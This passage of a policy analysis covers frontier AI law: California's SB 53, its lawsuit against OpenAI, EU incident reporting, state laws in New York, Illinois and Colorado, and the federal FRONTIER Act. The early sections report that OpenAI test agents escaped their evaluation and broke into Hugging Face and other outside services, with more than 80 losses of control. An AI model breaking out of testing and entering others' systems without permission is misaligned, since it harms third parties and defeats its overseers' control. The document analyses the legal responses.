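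There is no public sign that OpenAI filed an SB 53 report. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, explains that these reports are exempt from public-records law, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing. OpenAI might also have mentioned the problem in its confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but those cover only the assessments a company has made. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

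Snow may well have applied the definition correctly, but the result fits badly with the law's purpose. The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous new capabilities emerged. The ability to break out of a test and into another company is a good example of such a capability. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or greater risk, while SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on the answer. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

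OpenAI now also wants a wider law. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion. Newsom's advisers have since recommended a shorter reporting deadline, but that would not affect incidents that fall outside the law's definition.

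### What California's lawsuit rests on

The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

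Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks like the one on Hugging Face, though Bonta's phrase for these cases, "80 known incidents", could suggest that many. He also alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The sightings in late May support that claim.

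Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part within the first claim, but press accounts of the complaint don't mention it. The penalties also suggest that the state is relying mainly on general law. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be:

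80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Either way, the other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force it to monitor its models and secure its test environments.

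SB 53 can still be useful in such a case. The law makes large developers publish their safety practices, and a state can later call a published promise deceptive. Kumayama and colleagues noted in 2025 that a company's safety framework could also expose it to claims under California's general laws, including the false advertising law. A narrow law might therefore help partly by supplying evidence for claims under a broader one.

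OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

He is right that the problem is common. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models entered outside systems. But this doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI was careless. The independent investigation can't settle it either, because it covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

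### Reporting under the EU's rules

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025) also focuses on harm and doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, so the intrusion doesn't clearly fit it. Theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but in July it was unclear whether the models had taken any customer data.

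The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, fits the intrusion better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. If its five-day reporting deadline ran from 21 July, OpenAI's report would have been due by 26 July.

These duties may not cover a model before release. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside them, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Four members of the European Parliament share this worry, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act.

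The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). At least one duty, notifying the Commission of a new model, clearly starts during development.

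The Commission may not need to win that argument for this incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to the public and OpenAI therefore had reporting duties for at least one of the models involved. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape that involved only unreleased models would be a much better test of the Commission's view.

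According to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI told the Commission about the intrusion "bilaterally" before it told the public. That sounds less formal than an incident report. OpenAI did file a formal report after its agents took over a disused German wiki, but in September the Commission confirmed that the company had filed none about a May incident involving RubyGems, another outside service.

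*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents before the formal requests for information, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Bloomberg reports that the office also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings, and say it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. If proceedings open, OpenAI and Anthropic will have a strong reason to contest that interpretation.

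### A stronger frontier law, or no new law?

Supporters of frontier laws say the intrusion shows that the danger was real and that California's response was too weak. In 2024, eight members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Scott Wiener now says his vetoed bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI policy group, thinks the bill's mandatory audits and other duties could have helped prevent such losses of control.

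They may be right, but it is hard to know. A good auditor might have noticed that the test environment wasn't secure. But SB 1047 required only annual audits, and less than two months passed between the first sightings in late May and the break-in. A kill switch would have helped only once someone at OpenAI decided to use it, and OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

Newsom's office defends SB 53 as designed to be updated as threats change. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna wants federal regulation instead. But on 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to set up a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), which suggests that they don't think their states' laws are sufficient.

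People who prefer existing law can draw nearly the opposite lesson, because Bonta didn't need a compute threshold or 50 casualties to sue. His complaint describes AI developers as having responsibilities "like any business", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which SB 53 gives no agency the power to do.

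But the lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and a judge could still reject it. Public nuisance law also gives developers little guidance on how secure a test environment has to be. Bonta was also in an unusually strong position. OpenAI had made binding security commitments to him when he approved its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He may not have a similar agreement with the next company.

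A law based on use would have done even less. The EU's high-risk rules would not have covered the test even if they had already applied, because an internal hacking evaluation isn't one of the listed uses, such as hiring or lending. This supports the frontier-law approach of regulating developers during development. SB 53 covered the right company and failed mainly because of how it defines an incident.

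General law also worked only because Hugging Face and OpenAI both went public with the facts, which let Bonta know whom to subpoena. If SB 53 had required companies to report lost control even when it caused no death or injury, the 15-day reporting period would have started with the sightings in late May and ended around mid-June, before the break-in. The Office of Emergency Services couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the test, but it could have alerted Bonta, who might then have started asking questions in June instead of September.

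## New York, Illinois and the proposed federal law

New York and Illinois have both passed frontier laws modelled on SB 53, and a bill in Congress would take much the same approach nationally. Both states give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. In Illinois the shorter deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face case, because legislators there copied almost word for word California's definition of an incident, which counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill drops that condition, but it would also stop states from enforcing much of their own frontier laws.

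### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

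Much of RAISE's new text came from California's law. The New York bill originally applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law drops the cost test. As in California, the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

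The most important provision New York dropped from its bill would have required developers to hold back any model that posed too great a risk. CSIS, which compared nine frontier frameworks, points out that no authority could have made Anthropic restrict Mythos in April 2026, so the public had to rely on the company's own judgement. New York also removed whistleblower protection, the rule on distilled models and a requirement for outside evaluation. CSIS doesn't say which provisions legislators dropped before their vote in June 2025 and which they dropped in the deal with Hochul. Removing whistleblower protection is hard to defend, because the protection puts little burden on companies and every other state law and bill in the comparison includes it.

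New York kept the 72-hour deadline. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Pozza, Scott and White call this a marked departure from California's law. New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The office can write rules, so the law could become much more specific without another vote in the legislature.

Penalties start at $1 million per violation and rise to $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and private individuals can't sue. AlgeriaTech says the new office enforces the law, but PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) says the attorney general enforces it and the office handles oversight.

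### Illinois and compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but it doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework or an audit until January 2028. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic harm as SB 53. The final text sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, although CSIS lists it as 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

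The new requirement is an annual audit, for which a large developer must hire an outside auditor with access to experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

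The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. Even on request, the attorney general, who enforces the law, is entitled only to a redacted version.

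An auditor in Illinois checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which largely means checking whether the company did what it promised. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test each model's ability to help with biological weapons and not to release any model that scores above 80 percent. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test and kept to that limit, but the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 80 percent was a sensible limit.

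An Illinois audit would have helped settle what OpenAI's framework required, which OpenAI and The Midas Project disputed over GPT-5.3-Codex. An outsider with access to internal documents would have had to state whether the company had departed from the framework. But a company can pass this kind of audit by following a weak framework. CSIS cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, which found every company's risk management weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34 percent, and all of those companies could get a clean report in Illinois.

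OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, missing standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. Supporters want evidence that a company's procedures work in practice. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a possible next phase of regulation, in which companies must demonstrate what they previously only had to document.

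The dispute continued at a debate in Washington on 1 December, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said lawmakers must first define what an audit measures, and suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said his state was considering compulsory audits but worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

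In Illinois, the auditor measures a company against the statute and the company's own framework, so Schruers's objection is weaker there than it sounds. Fiefia's worry is harder to answer, because Illinois, like California, bans fees that depend on the audit's result but lets the developer choose its auditor. CSIS adds that many evaluators are independent researchers, and that legal duties and possible penalties could drive them out of a field that is short of people. The 2028 start gives the profession some time to grow.

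### From the moratorium to a federal bill

While the states were writing these laws, Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop them through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would try to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That ban did not become law either.

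President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that an order can't repeal a statute, but this one relies on lawsuits and the loss of federal funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order.

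Federal pressure seems to have stopped a frontier AI bill in Utah. Fiefia's bill had the same 10^26 threshold as California's law, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The administration also targeted Colorado's broader AI law.

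In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two large industry associations among the draft's supporters, and Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO among the critics of the block on state laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also wrote to oppose the block, which they expected technology companies to use in court against other state laws.

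Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft. The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides them into three classes by size. Developers in all three classes must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

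A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer is large if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A laboratory that had earned $200 million and spent $3 billion in that period would count as large, although its revenue would be far below the state laws' threshold. This definition fixes most of the weakness in SB 53's revenue test, but a laboratory with almost no sales would still be exempt from the framework requirement.

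A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough. It reports at least every six months, to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time. The developer still chooses its verifier, but the verifier has a reason to be strict that state auditors mostly lack, because it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

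The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Critics of the EU's high-risk tier complained that it gives benefits too little weight. Here the danger is the opposite. If a verifier simply compared averages, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster would count as:

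0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

A popular model could easily bring more than $1 billion in benefits, so it might pass despite posing a risk that few people would accept. The regulations would need to deal with this.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for frontier risks, partly because licensing verifiers is more flexible than fixing detailed technical standards in law. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 has almost no such requirements.

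The bill also widens the definition of an incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under this rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion by 24 July at the latest.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewals would require new findings. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so a company couldn't get around it by distillation. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other breaches would carry penalties of up to $1 million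 a day.

The bill's compute threshold is less well designed. The Under Secretary must review it every two years and consider improvements in algorithms, but may only raise it, even if those improvements have left it too high.

### Section 9(b) and the change to a floor

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws the clause targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal law.

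States would keep other powers, including the power to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and set rules for their own use of AI. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably go ahead, because it seems to rest on general law. A state law on hiring tools could probably stand too, if it applied to employers and not to model developers. California could arguably keep its whistleblower protection and still adopt shutdown powers, because neither is among the three areas.

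The July bill is much narrower in subject than the June draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the draft's preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas Section 9 has no end date. The sponsors clearly mean to displace laws that states have already passed, but a state could argue in court that a duty in force before the federal law isn't "new".

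On 19 November 2026 Trahan announced a revised outline that turns the clause into a *floor*, so that the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), the new version also expands incident reporting and adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

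With a federal floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Newsom's advisers want companies to report incidents within 48 hours. If California adopted that deadline but kept its narrow definition of an incident, it would require faster reporting than the federal law but cover fewer events. A court could compare only the deadlines and let California's stand, or compare the reporting rules as a whole and strike California's down.

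### After the midterm elections

The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. This helps supporters of a floor, but Trump can veto a bill, and 56 votes are too few to overcome a Senate filibuster. H.R. 9925 lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

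The next Congress will have many rival proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills to ban artificial superintelligence and to require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will be a member of the House and wants federal safety standards with independent checks. At the debate on 1 December, Schruers expected some progress on federal legislation, but neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

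State legislatures may well move first. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill.

### How much do the state laws conflict?

Industry's main argument for preemption is that differing state laws cost companies more than one national rule would. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

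About $561 billion of that figure, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if businesses adopt AI faster, not compliance costs. That projection depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The analysis also covers state AI laws in general. It counts 131 enacted in 2025 alone, very few of which were frontier laws. The estimate therefore provides almost no evidence of what it costs a company to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 together.

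Schruers's examples at the December debate have a similar problem. He described states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but the FRONTIER Act would leave laws protecting minors to the states. He also worried that small businesses would withdraw from states with difficult rules, but frontier laws hardly affect small businesses. Based on public estimates of training computation, CSIS thinks the state laws would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. Hendrix expects the same revenue threshold in the June draft to cover Anthropic, Google and Meta too.

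Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses that word, while *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework".

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
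| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue a year | Same | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Voluntary | Voluntary | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Usual maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day |
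| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, partly 2028 | Not law |

A company can obey all three state laws at once by following the strictest version of each rule, because none of the differences in the table would force it to break one state's law to obey another's. It would write one safety framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor for Illinois. It would still have to send reports to several agencies, and it could face a penalty in each state for the same false statement. These burdens are real but small for a company that spends billions on training.

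CSIS found the same pattern in its wider comparison. The frameworks impose the same basic duties on developers, who must write and publish a safety framework and assess and reduce risks. US bills have also grown more alike as legislators removed the most disputed provisions, and CSIS suggests that SB 53 set a template that other bills then followed. Michigan's bill, the main exception, would cover developers based on their spending on computation and let them decide whether and how to report incidents.

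The patchwork argument is stronger as a forecast. New York's new office can write rules that no other state has, and California may adopt its advisers' stricter plan. At a discussion in May, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws keep diverging (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)). Illinois's legislators evidently see some value in uniform rules, since SB 315 stops local governments in the state from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). A federal floor wouldn't prevent the divergence Jung described, because states could keep adding stricter rules.

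States reply that Congress has had its chance to legislate. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" and would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption. He said of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A three-year freeze passed in 2023, for example, would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act while Congress produced nothing to replace them.

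Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts. This would give companies most of the consistency they want, but under the strictest rules. They would probably not accept that, but the proposal would at least test how much they object to the number of rules rather than their strictness.

Even full preemption wouldn't give the largest developers a single set of rules. A company that sells its models in Europe would still have to meet the EU's broader duties, which differ from California's far more than New York's or Illinois's do.

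## Colorado's broad AI law, replaced before it applied

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement still covers a wide range of uses, from hiring to housing, but it drops the duties meant to stop AI systems from discriminating. It mostly keeps the duties owed to people turned down with the help of an AI system.

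### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. MSK's *Colorado Adopts Comprehensive AI Act Imposing Broad Disclosure Requirements* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, compared this approach to the EU's within days of the signing. The bill also had two of the same exemptions as the EU's law, for narrow procedural tasks and for finding patterns in past decisions.

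The central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race, age or disability. Including "impact" meant the definition could cover a tool that had an unlawful effect on one group even if no one intended it.

Developers had to give their customers documents describing the training data, the system's known limits and how they had tested it for bias. If a developer found that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. Deployers needed a risk-management programme. They had to write an impact assessment for each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and what the deployer had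 done about them.

In an enforcement case, the court would presume that a firm that did all this had taken reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A firm would also have a defence if it found and fixed its own violation and followed a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Firms in Colorado could use frameworks that already existed, while European firms are still waiting for new standards.

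Colorado's Act was less demanding than the EU's in several ways. It banned no practices, required no conformity assessments or public register, and dealt almost entirely with discrimination, whereas the EU's rules also cover health and safety. But it required more of deployers. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool in the EU mostly has to follow the provider's instructions and supervise the tool. In Colorado, the employer would also have had to write its own impact assessment, unless it had fewer than 50 staff and met some other conditions.

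### From reservations to repeal

When Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024, he wrote to legislators that they should "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, the National Law Review reported. He was worried about innovation and competition. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns and successfully pressed for a delay. One of them was Phil Weiser, the attorney general, who would have had to enforce the Act.

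Legislators failed to agree on amendments in 2025, and at a special session that August they only delayed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a working group on the recommendation of the state's Chamber of Commerce. The group included business and consumer representatives, and its meetings were not fully public. It published a draft replacement on 17 March 2026.

Sponsors introduced SB 26-189, the bill based on that draft, on 1 May. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 5 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lead sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who had also sponsored the 2024 Act. He called the bill "98%" the working group's proposal, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026), but he wasn't pleased with it. In Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money"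 Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026), he blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies had spent on influencing AI policy and the Trump administration's different direction on AI.

### The lawsuits and the federal campaign

On 9 April 2026, while the draft was waiting for a sponsor, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 Act. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sorts the company's claims into four arguments:

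- The Act violates free speech by making xAI change what its chatbot Grok says on contested subjects, and by compelling disclosures about bias.
- It regulates conduct that happens entirely outside Colorado.
- Its key terms are too vague.
- It denies equal protection, because its definition of discrimination leaves out the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

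The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April with its own equal-protection claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that a deployer afraid of liability would adjust its system until the differences between groups disappeared, and would therefore be making decisions based on race or sex.

The free-speech claim looks overstated. The Act excluded chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so most of what Grok says about politics would have fallen outside it. The Justice Department's argument is more serious, since it can be easier for a firm to equalize results across groups than to prove that a difference is lawful. Still, the Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so a difference between groups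 was not automatically a violation. No court has ruled on either argument.

President Trump had already singled out Colorado in his executive order of December 2025. He warned that the Act might force models to give false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently, according to Jacobs in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law*. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement on when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. A court could reject the agency's view. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's law, about two months after the state had repealed it.

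### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of the old Act's "high-risk artificial intelligence system". It applies when such a tool "materially influences" a decision. It covers nearly the same areas of life as the old Act, but omits legal services.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
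| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | None |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; more on request |
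| Correction | Incorrect personal data | The same, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Exempt from some duties, on conditions | No exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | Defence for firms that found and fixed it themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

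The new law centers on notice, explanation, correction and human review. The 2024 Act included all four, and some of its versions were stronger. Under that Act, a deployer that could contact people directly couldn't simply post a notice, and it had to give the main reasons for a refusal without waiting for a request.

Removing the small-business exemption also added little to small firms' duties. The exemption covered the risk programme, the impact assessments and a public statement on the deployer's website, and the new law doesn't require these of anyone. The old Act would already have required a firm with 30 employees to give people notice, reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal, as the new law does. The main added duty for such a firm is to keep compliance records for three years after each decision.

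The new law is stricter in other places. It sets the 30-day deadline, which the old Act lacked. It also sensibly addresses automation bias by defining proper human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the relevant evidence, have the authority to reverse the decision, and not simply default to the system's output.

Under the new law, if a tool leads to illegal discrimination, a court must divide the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. The law also voids contract terms that make one side pay for the other's discriminatory acts. Holland & Knight (2026) say this change requires an immediate review of contracts with AI suppliers. Under the old Act, a large software company might have used its standard terms to pass the whole risk to a small employer.

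The Act exempts most health-care providers and insurers covered by federal health-privacy law, except when they act as employers, though they must give patients a general notice. The attorney general's department said in October that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). This is odd, because the Act covers decisions about public benefits, and governments make most of those. The EU's high-risk rules do cover public authorities.

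### One refused rental application

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment in Denver. The property manager, a company with 30 employees, uses a screening tool that scores applicants from 0 to 100. She gets 41 and the company turns her down. The tool has confused her with someone of the same name who was once evicted.

Under the 2024 Act, the company would have had to tell her before the decision that it was using AI and for what purpose. After refusing her, it would have had to give the main reasons, say how much the score had contributed, and name the type and source of the data. She would probably have seen the word "eviction" and known that something was wrong. She could then have corrected the record and appealed to a person.

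Under the 2026 Act, the notice may be a link beside the application form. Within 30 days the applicant gets a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it. She has to ask to find out which tool it was, who made it and where its data came from. She can have the eviction record corrected, but not the score of 41. A person must reconsider her application if that is commercially reasonable.

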